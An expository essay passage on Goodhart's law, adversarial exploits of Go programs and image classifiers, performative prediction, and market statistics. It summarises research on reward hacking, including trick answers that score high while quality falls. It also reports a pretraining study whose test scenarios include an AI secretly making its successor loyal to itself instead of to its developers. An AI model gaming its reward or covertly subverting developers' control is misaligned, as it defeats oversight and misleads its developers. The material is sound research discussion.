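A summary can also fail because the person using it selects for it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

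Regressional Goodhart occurs because a measure M usually equals the goal G plus some error, so selecting for high M selects for high error as well as high G. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be good, but not as good as their height suggests. If goal and error follow independent bell curves and the goal has four times the variance of the error, a formula in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) implies that about four-fifths of a very high score comes from the goal and the rest from error, so someone who knows this can discount the score.

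Extremal Goodhart is harder to correct. Here, selection reaches unusual cases in which the ordinary relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with a model that produces three kinds of answer:

| Answer | How often | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
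| Trick | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the model's ordinary answers, score and quality have a correlation of 0.88. Now suppose someone generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Answers generated | Average score of the one kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of four answers helps, because it usually avoids the merely fair ones. But a batch of 100 contains a trick answer 87 per cent of the time, and the trick answer always gets the highest score. As the batch grows, the score therefore keeps rising while quality falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same process in training. Strong optimization pushes a model towards kinds of output that were rare in the data used to build the score, and superficial signs of quality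 can dominate the score for those outputs.

How bad this gets depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors follow a bell curve. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, higher scores among the top scorers go with lower values of the goal. The effect also depends on whether the errors are related to the goal. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors occur mainly when the goal's value is low, and for one setting of their formula, raising an already high score cutoff tenfold reduces the average value of the goal a hundredfold.

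Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on the measure or its causes and breaks the connection to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, even though the windmills themselves will slow the wind. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an AI model's informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a scoring system may learn to reward length. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.

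In adversarial Goodhart, someone else with different aims exploits the summary. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The loan applicants who borrow just to improve their repayment record are another example. Trading signals can also fade when other investors exploit them.

In each case, selection or intervention changes the probabilities under which the summary worked. A forecaster can sometimes allow for this change, for example by accounting for how people will react to a published forecast.

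### Concepts in chess and Go

If opponents punish bad summaries, competition might also force players to find good ones. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations the network developed during training. This supports the natural abstraction hypothesis in one narrow setting, though AlphaZero and people share the same board, pieces and definition of winning, which leaves less room for their concepts to differ.

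AlphaZero also seems to have concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted some of them and taught them to four grandmasters. To find the concepts, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines it had considered, and looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the preferred line from the others. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), their earlier account of the work, explains this method.

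They then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Of the rest, they removed another 27.1 per cent, keeping only concepts that could be expressed better using the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games than its activity on human games.

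In one example, most players would continue a kingside attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to begin regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. After studying examples like this, all four grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions.

Concepts can therefore differ at first and still be learnable. But four people is a small sample, and Schut and colleagues had chosen concepts that were easy to teach, at least to another network. Many of the discarded candidates were probably familiar ideas or quirks of single positions. We can't tell from the experiment whether some were useful concepts that people couldn't learn.

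In the board game Go, players capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported that KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, could lose large groups arranged in a ring because it failed to recognise that they were in danger. This happened even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to exploit the mistake without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

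KataGo must have had a way of judging whether a group was safe that was good enough for superhuman play. But it failed on ring-shaped groups, which human players handle easily. People can apply the rule about empty points to a group of any shape, while KataGo had apparently learned something that matched the rule only for the shapes it usually encountered. Self-play would not easily have corrected this, because an opponent with the same blind spot would be unlikely to exploit it.

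Several programs made the same mistake, so it was probably not a quirk of one network. Learning systems, especially those with similar designs and training, can come to share a concept that differs from the human one.

KataGo's developers later added positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the retrained program against new opponents. One still won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version. The developers added more examples, but another opponent, using a larger, more elongated ring, won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, which was searching far more positions per move. These win rates were lower than against the original program, so training had made the weakness harder to exploit, but KataGo had not learned a rule that covered all rings.

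### Features people do not see

Image classifiers have a similar problem. A change too small for a person to notice can make them mislabel a photograph. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the networks were often using real patterns in the data that predict the label well but that people don't perceive. They called these patterns non-robust features, because tiny changes to an image can reverse them. Many researchers had treated the errors as faults in the networks.

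In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly so that a classifier assigned them to a different class, then labelled each image with that class. To a person, nearly all the labels looked wrong. Yet a new network trained on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the patterns people could not see must have carried useful information. In another experiment, they made training images that kept mainly the features that small changes could not reverse. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier much harder to fool.

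*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are less useful than ordinary ones, because a network cannot learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular trained network. Only the first kind suggests that the data contain a predictive concept people lack.

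### Exposing concepts or improving them

These examples could mean that adversaries expose concepts that were never really shared, or that they push systems towards better concepts, which are more likely to be shared because they work in more situations.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem helps to explain the first reading. Its error terms are averages, so they give little weight to rare cases. Suppose a program's concept of a safe group differs from a person's in one position in a million, and nothing else reveals which positions those are. Knowing the program's verdict leaves, on average, only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the person's. The two concepts are almost identical by the theorem's measure, but an opponent who can steer the game towards the exceptional positions may reach one in every game.

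The second reading is right when the opponent finds the exceptions and the system learns a general rule from them. Self-play did this well enough for AlphaZero to learn many human chess concepts. In Go, self-play apparently missed the exceptions involving rings of stones. When outside opponents supplied them, KataGo learned to handle some rings but not others. Competition also reinforces any concept that helps a system win, whether or not people share it, and AlphaZero learned its unfamiliar concepts from the same self-play as its familiar ones.

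## Reflexive systems: when a description changes what it describes

A prediction can also fail when nobody wants it to. Suppose an economist expects a wheat surplus next year and publishes a forecast of low prices. Farmers who believe it plant other crops, which prevents the surplus and may even raise the price. The philosopher R. C. Buck discussed this case in 1963, and *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) uses it to ask when such reactions make prediction impossible.

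The wheat market is a reflexive system, meaning that its behaviour changes in response to descriptions or predictions of it. Opponents in a game also respond to what others expect of them, but they gain when the expectation turns out wrong. The farmers want a good price and don't care whether the economist is right. They would have switched crops anyway if they had foreseen the oversupply. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the same side road to everyone leaving a concert. The road jams, so the predicted travel time is wrong, though no driver was trying to mislead the app.

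If someone wants a forecast to fail and controls the outcome, no correct public forecast is possible. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) compared the forecaster to a player in a game of matching coins who has to show a coin first. They doubted that people often try to make forecasts fail in practice. Harel is less sure that this is rare, and suggests that firms under a price cap sometimes produce less than officials predicted so that the shortage discredits the cap. Such cases are hard to confirm because the firms would hide what they were doing.

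### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

When people react to a forecast without trying to falsify it, the forecaster can take their reaction into account. Grunberg and Modigliani proved in 1954 that this can work, as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election polls the same year. Let F be the published forecast and R(F) the outcome once people have reacted to it. A correct forecast is a fixed point, a value for which

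R(F) = F.

They showed that a fixed point exists if the outcome has to stay between two limits and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Take a single outcome, such as a share between 0 and 1. When F is 0, R(F) − F is zero or above, because the outcome can't be less than 0. When F is 1, it is zero or below, because the outcome can't be more than 1. Since R(F) − F changes continuously as F goes from 0 to 1, it must equal zero for some F in that range. For several outcomes at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

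The theorem doesn't tell a forecaster how to find the fixed point. An obvious method is to publish a forecast, see what happens, and use the result as the next forecast. Suppose that

outcome = a + b × forecast.

The fixed point is a/(1 − b), and each round multiplies the forecast's distance from it by b.

A weekly street festival that people prefer when it is crowded might have a = 0.3 and b = 0.4. The fixed point is then 0.5, where half the town attends. If the organisers first forecast 0.9 and then use each week's outcome as the next forecast, the outcomes are 0.66, 0.564 and about 0.526, and the forecasts soon settle at 0.5.

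A bridge that commuters avoid when they expect traffic might have a = 1.25 and b = −1.5. The fixed point is again 0.5, so a forecast that half the commuters will use the bridge would be exactly right. But a forecast of 0.52 leads to an outcome of 0.47. Forecasting 0.47 the next day leads to 0.545, and forecasting that leads to 0.4325. Each day the error changes direction and grows by half. Since a share can't go below 0 or above 1, the forecasts end up alternating between an empty bridge and one that every commuter uses.

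The forecasting method causes this failure, because the commuters follow the same simple rule every day. A forecaster can work out that rule from the first two rounds, where lowering the forecast by 0.05 raised the outcome by 0.075, so b = −1.5. A forecaster who doesn't know the rule can instead move the forecast halfway towards the outcome each time. Starting from 0.52, this gives 0.495 and then 0.50125, which is already very close to 0.5, where the forecast matches the outcome.

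A summary of a reflexive system like the bridge traffic needs to include the forecast, because today's traffic depends on the forecast that commuters have seen as well as on yesterday's traffic. A summary that leaves out the forecast is not closed, but adding the forecast as another variable can fix this.

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Commuters avoiding traffic are hermits, while depositors in a bank run are trackers, because each withdraws money for fear that the others will. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when the forecaster could not have predicted the outcome privately. In the linear example with a = 0 and b = 1, every forecast comes true, so forecasters in two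 identical towns could publish different forecasts and both be right. This is a problem for the idea that the world alone determines which descriptions are good.

### When no single forecast is correct

Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the forecast. A fixed point may therefore exist without any forecaster finding it. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

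Continuity is also a strong assumption. Harel mentions that shops charge $39.99 because they expect demand to drop suddenly at $40, and that people tend to round the numbers they hear. If the reaction jumps at some value, there may be no fixed point. Sometimes nobody can even write down R. In one of Harel's examples, a forecast that an asteroid will hit the Earth prompts an engineer to invent a way of stopping it. Harel acknowledges that inventions spoil ordinary predictions too, but a forecast of disaster makes some inventions much more likely.

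Schools may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some threshold, so a tiny change in the prediction can change the outcome a lot. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that even with such jumps, a forecaster who may randomize can efficiently learn forecasts that match outcomes on average, including within many subgroups. The proof allows the forecast to influence outcomes in any way, but assumes that the forecast does not change the information used to make it.

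Suppose, for example, that an event becomes 1 percentage point more likely than forecast whenever the forecast is 50 per cent or lower, and 1 point less likely whenever the forecast is higher. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 50 per cent and a value very slightly above it will be right on average, because the errors cancel.

This forecast is also almost useless, since it gives even odds every time. Its average squared error is 0.25, the largest any forecast can have in this example. A forecast of 0 per cent would make the event happen only 1 per cent of the time, for an average squared error of 0.01. A forecast that matches the outcomes can therefore still be a poor one if a different forecast would have made the outcomes easier to predict.

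### Performative prediction

Much of the recent work on this problem follows *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which replaced the single forecast with a machine-learning model. In one example, a bank predicts which borrowers will default and charges the risky ones more interest. The higher payments make those borrowers more likely to default. The bank retrains its model on the new data, which changes its decisions and therefore the data again.

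Let θ stand for the model's parameters, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. Let L(θ, D) be its average loss, a measure of its errors, on data from D. A model θₛ is performatively stable if it remains the best fit to the data produced after people start using it:

L(θₛ, D(θₛ)) ≤ L(θ, D(θₛ)) for every θ.

A model θₒ is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that the other model would itself produce:

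L(θₒ, D(θₒ)) ≤ L(θ, D(θ)) for every θ.

Retraining a stable model on its own data changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that distance. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

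The other two symbols, γ and β, describe the loss. γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. When γ is large, models near the best one have noticeably higher loss, so a small change in the data does not move the best model far. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two candidate models by at most εβ/γ, which is why this number has to be below 1.

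For the festival and the bridge, the model is a single number and the loss is squared error, so β equals γ and ε equals |b|. The condition becomes |b| < 1, which holds for the festival but not for the bridge. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions is dropped, though it does not always fail.

Even when retraining converges, the stable model may not be the best one. Their example uses two types of coin. For one type, forecasting heads with probability 1/2 + θ makes the chance of heads 1/2 + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's bias without any forecast. For the other type, the signs of θ and μ are reversed. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

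Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. The stable model forecasts a 75 per cent chance of heads, which matches how often heads comes up. The optimal model forecasts 83 per cent, but heads comes up only 77 per cent of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable.

Perdomo and colleagues showed that, under suitable conditions on the loss, the stable and optimal models are close together when ε is small. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasize in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart in general. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that stability is much easier to check, because the check requires only the data that the current model produces. Checking that a model is optimal would require knowing how the world would react to every alternative.

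This gives the natural abstraction hypothesis some support when reactions are weak. Two learners that start with different parameters but use the same kind of model and loss will reach the same stable model by retraining. But a learner that minimizes its loss by influencing the data may settle on a different model, and the world it describes will then be different too.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews later methods for cases where simple retraining does badly. Some limit how far a model can change in one round, and others combine results from several earlier rounds. Both work on the same principle as moving halfway in the bridge example.

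Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, asked what a sample can reveal about a population when both may react to the model. Their theory also covers populations with memory, whose response depends on their present condition as well as on the latest model. In the worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while everyone else does the opposite, so the model looks accurate until an institution uses it widely.

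Rodemann and colleagues illustrated this with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. In their example, a job centre uses a model to find people at high risk of long-term unemployment and offers them training. If the training works, many of them find jobs, which makes the model's predictions wrong. The researchers proved limits on how much less accurate such a model could be across the whole population than in the sample. These limits get looser as the centre assigns more people to training, so the centre can be less sure of what it has learned. The limits describe the worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller.

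*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) criticizes this field for treating such feedback as a technical problem to solve by finding an equilibrium. It argues that every applied model changes the world it describes, and that institutions should keep responding to those changes.

### Changing policies and changing people

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship observed under one government policy may not hold under another, because people make decisions differently when the policy changes. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, is closely related to Goodhart's law.

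The usual example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. For some years after the Second World War, unemployment in several countries tended to be low when inflation was high. This relationship depended partly on price rises taking people by surprise, so a government could not rely on it to reduce unemployment permanently by accepting higher inflation. Once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and most of the gain in employment disappears.

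Lucas wanted economists to start from things that a new policy would leave unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and work out behaviour from those. He did not rule out a stable summary of an economy. In the bridge example, a and b have this role, since they stay the same while the traffic swings back and forth. Equally stable quantities are hard to find in a real economy.

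The philosopher Ian Hacking studied how people react to being classified. Unlike electrons, people can embrace or resist a label, and either response can change what members of the group have in common. Researchers then revise their description, and people may react to the new version too. Hacking called this a looping effect, and he called the categories involved interactive kinds.

One of Hacking's main examples was multiple personality. As the diagnosis became widely known in the 1970s and 1980s, patients began to show many more personalities than earlier patients had, and clinicians changed their account of the condition. Someone who learned the concept from medical records of the 1950s would have expected quite different patients from someone who learned it in the 1980s, though both could have described the patients of their time accurately. A concept like this may need a date attached,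 and on Hacking's account it may never stop changing.

### Concepts that become predictive because people use them

Using a concept can also make it a better description of the world. If two governments draw a straight border across an empty desert, the line at first matches nothing on the ground. Once they enforce it and people settle there, it predicts which currency shops accept, which laws the police enforce and what children learn at school. An observer could find the border by looking at any one of these, and its position explains why they all change in the same place. The border has become close to a natural latent, even though the landscape did not determine its position.

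Money works in a similar way. A baker accepts a banknote because other people will accept it later, and they accept it for the same reason. If everyone expected the note to be worthless, nobody would accept it, so that expectation would also be a fixed point. The paper's physical properties do not determine which fixed point a society reaches.

A commenter discussing Wentworth's introduction to his project suggested that an otherwise unnatural concept can become natural if sufficiently influential agents use it, because it then helps to predict things far away. Wentworth agreed, and added that this can happen even without agents. If the Earth were destroyed and only one tree survived, most of its DNA would not help to predict anything far away. But as long as there are many genetically similar trees, the features their DNA has in common help to predict all of them.

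The sociologist Donald MacKenzie distinguishes between a model that people only use, a model whose use changes what they do, and a model whose use makes the world more like the model. A well-known example of the third kind is a formula for pricing financial options, which traders helped make accurate by using it. The bridge forecasts were of the second kind, since they changed what commuters did without becoming more accurate.

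AI systems that learn about human societies should find money and borders very useful concepts, which is a good reason to expect them to share these concepts with people. But this convergence is weaker than the kind Wentworth's hypothesis suggests for a gas. A mind that knew only the physics of the desert would not arrive at the border people drew there, and knowing the border will stop helping to predict much if people stop acting on it.

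### Training AI models on text about AI

A large language model learns by predicting text, and its training text includes a lot of news, fiction and research about AI. If those texts often show AI systems deceiving people or seeking power, a model asked to act as an AI assistant might learn to do the same. Writing about the behavior people fear from AI would then help to cause it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from ordinary text. Another learned from text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. The remaining two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total and showed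 AI systems facing important decisions. The AI systems chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

They then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In a typical scenario, an AI system designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the system's own. The artificial documents covered the scenarios based on articles and interviews, but not those based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before any training as an assistant:

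| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect, even on scenarios they did not cover. Those about misaligned AI had a small effect on the scenarios they covered and none on the others. The comparison between the first two models, which differed by 14 percentage points on one set and 18 on the other, is the best evidence about human-written text. But the filter removed many kinds of text, so the result does not show that gloomy predictions in particular were responsible.

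Tice and colleagues then trained all four models further, in the same way, to be helpful and safe assistants. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action in 34 per cent of the article scenarios, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with extra documents about aligned AI. Adding those documents only during the last 1 per cent of initial training worked almost as well as including them throughout. The extra documents lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

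After the further training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text, which self-fulfilling predictions alone do not explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. If so, deleting every pessimistic text about AI could be counterproductive.

The effect on a modern AI system could be quite different. The models in this study were small, and they only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than carrying out a long task with real opportunities to cheat. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition and did not use the reinforcement learning that leading companies now rely on. The artificial documents also matched the test unusually closely, with around 2,800 for each article scenario, although the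 results on the textbook scenarios show that the models learned more than a list of answers. In a separate test, the documents about aligned AI did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of harmful examples.

The experiment also covers only half of the feedback loop. It measures how writing about AI changes models, but the behaviour of those models will affect what people write next, and later models will learn from that. Whether the loop settles depends on the combined strength of both effects, just as the outcome at the festival and on the bridge depended on the size of b.

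## Markets: stable structure, unpredictable returns

Financial markets have the same kind of feedback, because traders who act on a forecast of a price also move the price. Market records are detailed enough for economists to check which summaries have stayed accurate. For decades, a few numbers have described how share prices move together. Nobody has found numbers that predict the direction of prices as reliably.

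### How share prices move together

Suppose an analyst records the returns (percentage changes in price) of N shares over T days. With 500 shares, there are 124,750 pairwise correlations. To see whether a few common movements account for these correlations, the analyst arranges them in a square table and calculates its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how much the returns vary along one weighted mixture of the shares. The average eigenvalue is always 1.

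Some eigenvalues will exceed 1 by luck, because unrelated shares sometimes rise and fall together over a limited number of days. If all the shares are unrelated and N and T are both large, random matrix theory predicts that the largest eigenvalue will be close to

(1 + √(N/T))².

For 500 shares and 1,000 days, this is about 2.9. An eigenvalue well above the bound is evidence of a real common movement.

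In *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices*, Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues applied this test to 406 large US companies over 1,309 days in the 1990s. The largest eigenvalue was 25 times the bound. Its mixture contained every share in roughly equal amounts, so it represented the market as a whole. After they adjusted the noise level to fit the data, 94 per cent of the eigenvalues looked like noise. The other 6 per cent, about 24 mixtures, accounted for 26 per cent of the variation.

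Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in half-hourly returns of 1,000 US shares in *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data* (2001). The mixtures ranked below the market mostly corresponded to industries, and the others to very large companies or firms from particular regions. The top two or three mixtures stayed much the same for long periods, while those closer to the bound were less stable.

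Rice (2026), in *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, tested 49 US industry portfolios in 250-day windows and found between four and nine eigenvalues above the bound at all times since 1990, though their sizes changed a lot. The market accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the window ending in June 2012 and 30 per cent in the one ending in September 2026.

The market's common movement is close to being a natural latent between two large groups of shares. Redundancy requires that the movement can be estimated from either group alone. Laloux and colleagues' largest eigenvalue implies an average correlation of about 0.15 between shares. With that correlation, the average return of any 200 shares accounts for about 97 per cent of the variance of the common movement.

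The market's return accounts for most, but not all, of the dependence between the industries Rice studied. Rice measured how much information the returns of eight carbon-intensive industries provide about the same-day returns of four financial industries. The average was about 1.2 bits, falling to 0.25 bits once the market's return was known. The remaining information was statistically significant in every window and peaked in October 2008, so a good summary needs some industry factors as well as the market.

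It is less clear how many factors to keep. *Signal and Noise in Financial Correlation Matrices* argues that real correlations can be measured even in the part of the spectrum that looks random. *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory* (Bouchaud and Potters, 2009) reports that the noise formula fits that part rather badly, and suggests that large sectors may coexist with many smaller ones. If so, two careful analysts would agree on the market and the main industries but might keep different numbers of minor factors.

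### Why returns are hard to predict

Knowing that banks and insurers move together does not tell you whether they will rise tomorrow. In 1965 the economist Paul Samuelson explained why a well-functioning market should give no such hint. Suppose that today's price is the best available estimate of what an asset will eventually be worth:

Pₜ = E[V | information at time t].

Tomorrow's price will be the best estimate given tomorrow's information. If traders could already tell that the estimate was going to rise, today's estimate would be too low, and so not the best one. It follows that

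E[Pₜ₊₁ | information at time t] = Pₜ.

Suppose a company's shares will be worth $100 if a regulator approves its drug and nothing otherwise. Traders put the chance of approval at 60 per cent, so the price is $60. Tomorrow's trial results will change that chance to either 80 or 40 per cent, with equal probability. Everyone knows the price will move by $20, but not in which direction. If traders analysed public information better, the direction would be no easier to guess from that information, because the price would already reflect their analysis.

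Samuelson assumes that the price equals the expected value. In practice, investors want a reward for taking risks, so shares rise on average, and the reward may vary predictably.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz added a different objection in 1980. If prices already reflected everything that research could discover, nobody would earn anything by paying for research, and without research prices could not reflect those discoveries. They concluded that prices must stay predictable enough to cover the cost of research. In a standard model of a trader with a fixed aversion to risk, Rice shows that the value of a signal equals the information it gives about future payoffs, divided by that aversion. As data become cheaper, traders should therefore buy more of them, making prices less predictable.

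Little predictability is left. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) reports that forecasts rarely explain more than 5 per cent of the variance of returns. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025) puts the figure at 1 to 2 per cent for the best machine-learning models of monthly returns on the whole US market. A forecast that explains 1 per cent of the variance correctly predicts whether a return will be above or below average about 53 per cent of the time. An investor can make money from that, but it leaves nearly all of the variation unexplained.

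### Predictors that fade after publication

Economists have published many variables that seem to predict which shares will do better than others. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 of them. Compared with the years covered by the original studies, returns from trading on these variables were 26 per cent lower between the end of a study's data and its publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication.

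The middle period helps to separate two causes. Researchers who try many variables tend to publish those that worked, some only by luck. Lucky results do not carry over to new data, so this bias should reduce returns as soon as the original sample ends. McLean and Pontiff treat 26 per cent as the most that this bias could explain, since some traders may have learned of a predictor before publication. They attribute the further fall of 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

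Two other findings support this. Returns stayed higher for strategies using shares that are risky or expensive to trade, where investors find it harder to compete the profit away. After publication, each strategy's returns became more correlated with those of other published strategies, as you would expect if the same investors had adopted them.

The two causes are harder to separate for newer research. In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) found that the fall in a predictor's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, was 5 percentage points larger for each later year of publication. The year alone explained 30 per cent of the differences between predictors. Investors could now be putting more money into trading on new research, or researchers could be searching through more variables before they find one that works. The other strong signs of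 a coming fall, such as the number of operations needed to calculate a predictor, point to overfitting.

The part due to trading matters most for shared concepts. If enough investors learn the same predictor and trade on it, it will predict returns less well, whereas two observers can both learn the temperature of a gas without changing it.

### A formula that traders may have helped to make accurate

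Publication seems to have had the opposite effect on option prices, at least for a while. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price K on a given date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for its value:

C = S·Φ(d₁) − K·e^(−rτ)·Φ(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)τ] / (σ√τ) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√τ.

S is the share price, r the interest rate and τ the time left. Φ(d) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below d. The volatility σ measures how much the share's price tends to vary over a year.

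The formula does not require a forecast of the share's expected return. A trader who sells an option can cancel the risk by continually adjusting a holding of the share, and under the formula's assumptions this costs the same whichever way the share is expected to go. The formula prices every option on a share using a single unobserved number, σ.

This makes the formula easy to test. An analyst can work backwards from the price of each option to the σ that would produce it. If the formula is right, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should give the same σ.

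MacKenzie tells the history in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). When an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, prices fitted the formula poorly. Black then began selling sheets of theoretical prices, which traders carried onto the exchange floor. They bought options that looked cheap by the formula and sold those that looked expensive, which pulled prices towards it. The fit was close by the mid-1980s, but it broke down after the stock market crash of October 1987 and has never fully recovered.

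Since then, options on share indexes that pay out after a large fall have implied a higher σ than other options. This can make a large difference to the price. For example, if the interest rate is zero, the right to sell a $100 share for $80 in three months' time is worth 4 cents when σ is 20 per cent and 40 cents when it is 30 per cent. Traders now describe index options with a curve of σ values instead of a single number.

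It is hard to prove that using the formula made it accurate. Over the same years, commissions fell and borrowing money or shares became easier, which brought the market closer to the formula's assumptions. MacKenzie accepts that these changes contributed to its accuracy. Lyndon Moore and Steve Juh found that investors in Johannesburg priced similar contracts fairly sensibly in the early twentieth century, long before the formula existed. Espen Haug and Nassim Taleb, who have both traded options, argue that traders relied on their own rules of thumb and never really used the formula. Nobody can observe how prices on the Chicago exchange would have developed without the formula, so MacKenzie's case rests mainly on timing and on what traders told him.

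### Is trading close to a critical point?

No news of comparable size preceded the crash of 1987. Events like this have led some physicists to suspect that markets stay near a critical point, where small disturbances can grow to any size.

Most of the evidence comes from self-exciting models, also called Hawkes processes, in which each event makes further events more likely. An event might be an order or a change in price. Events arrive at the rate

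λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ),

where μ is the rate of events with outside causes, the sum covers all earlier events, and φ describes how the influence of each one fades. The branching ratio n is the average number of events that one event directly triggers. Each outside event therefore leads, on average, to

1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n)

events in total, counting itself. That is 10 events if n is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. At n = 1 the total has no limit, and the model is critical.

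Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, proposed n as a measure of how much a market reacts to itself. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, then estimated that n was close to 1 for a heavily traded contract on US shares. Researchers still report high estimates. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) examined 2,787 electricity contracts and concluded that about 95 per cent of orders were reactions to earlier orders, in both calm and stressed conditions.

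These estimates may be too high. Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, objected that a changing μ can look like self-excitation. A shortcut from Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, makes it easy to see why. Count the events in many equal windows of time, and then

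n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance).

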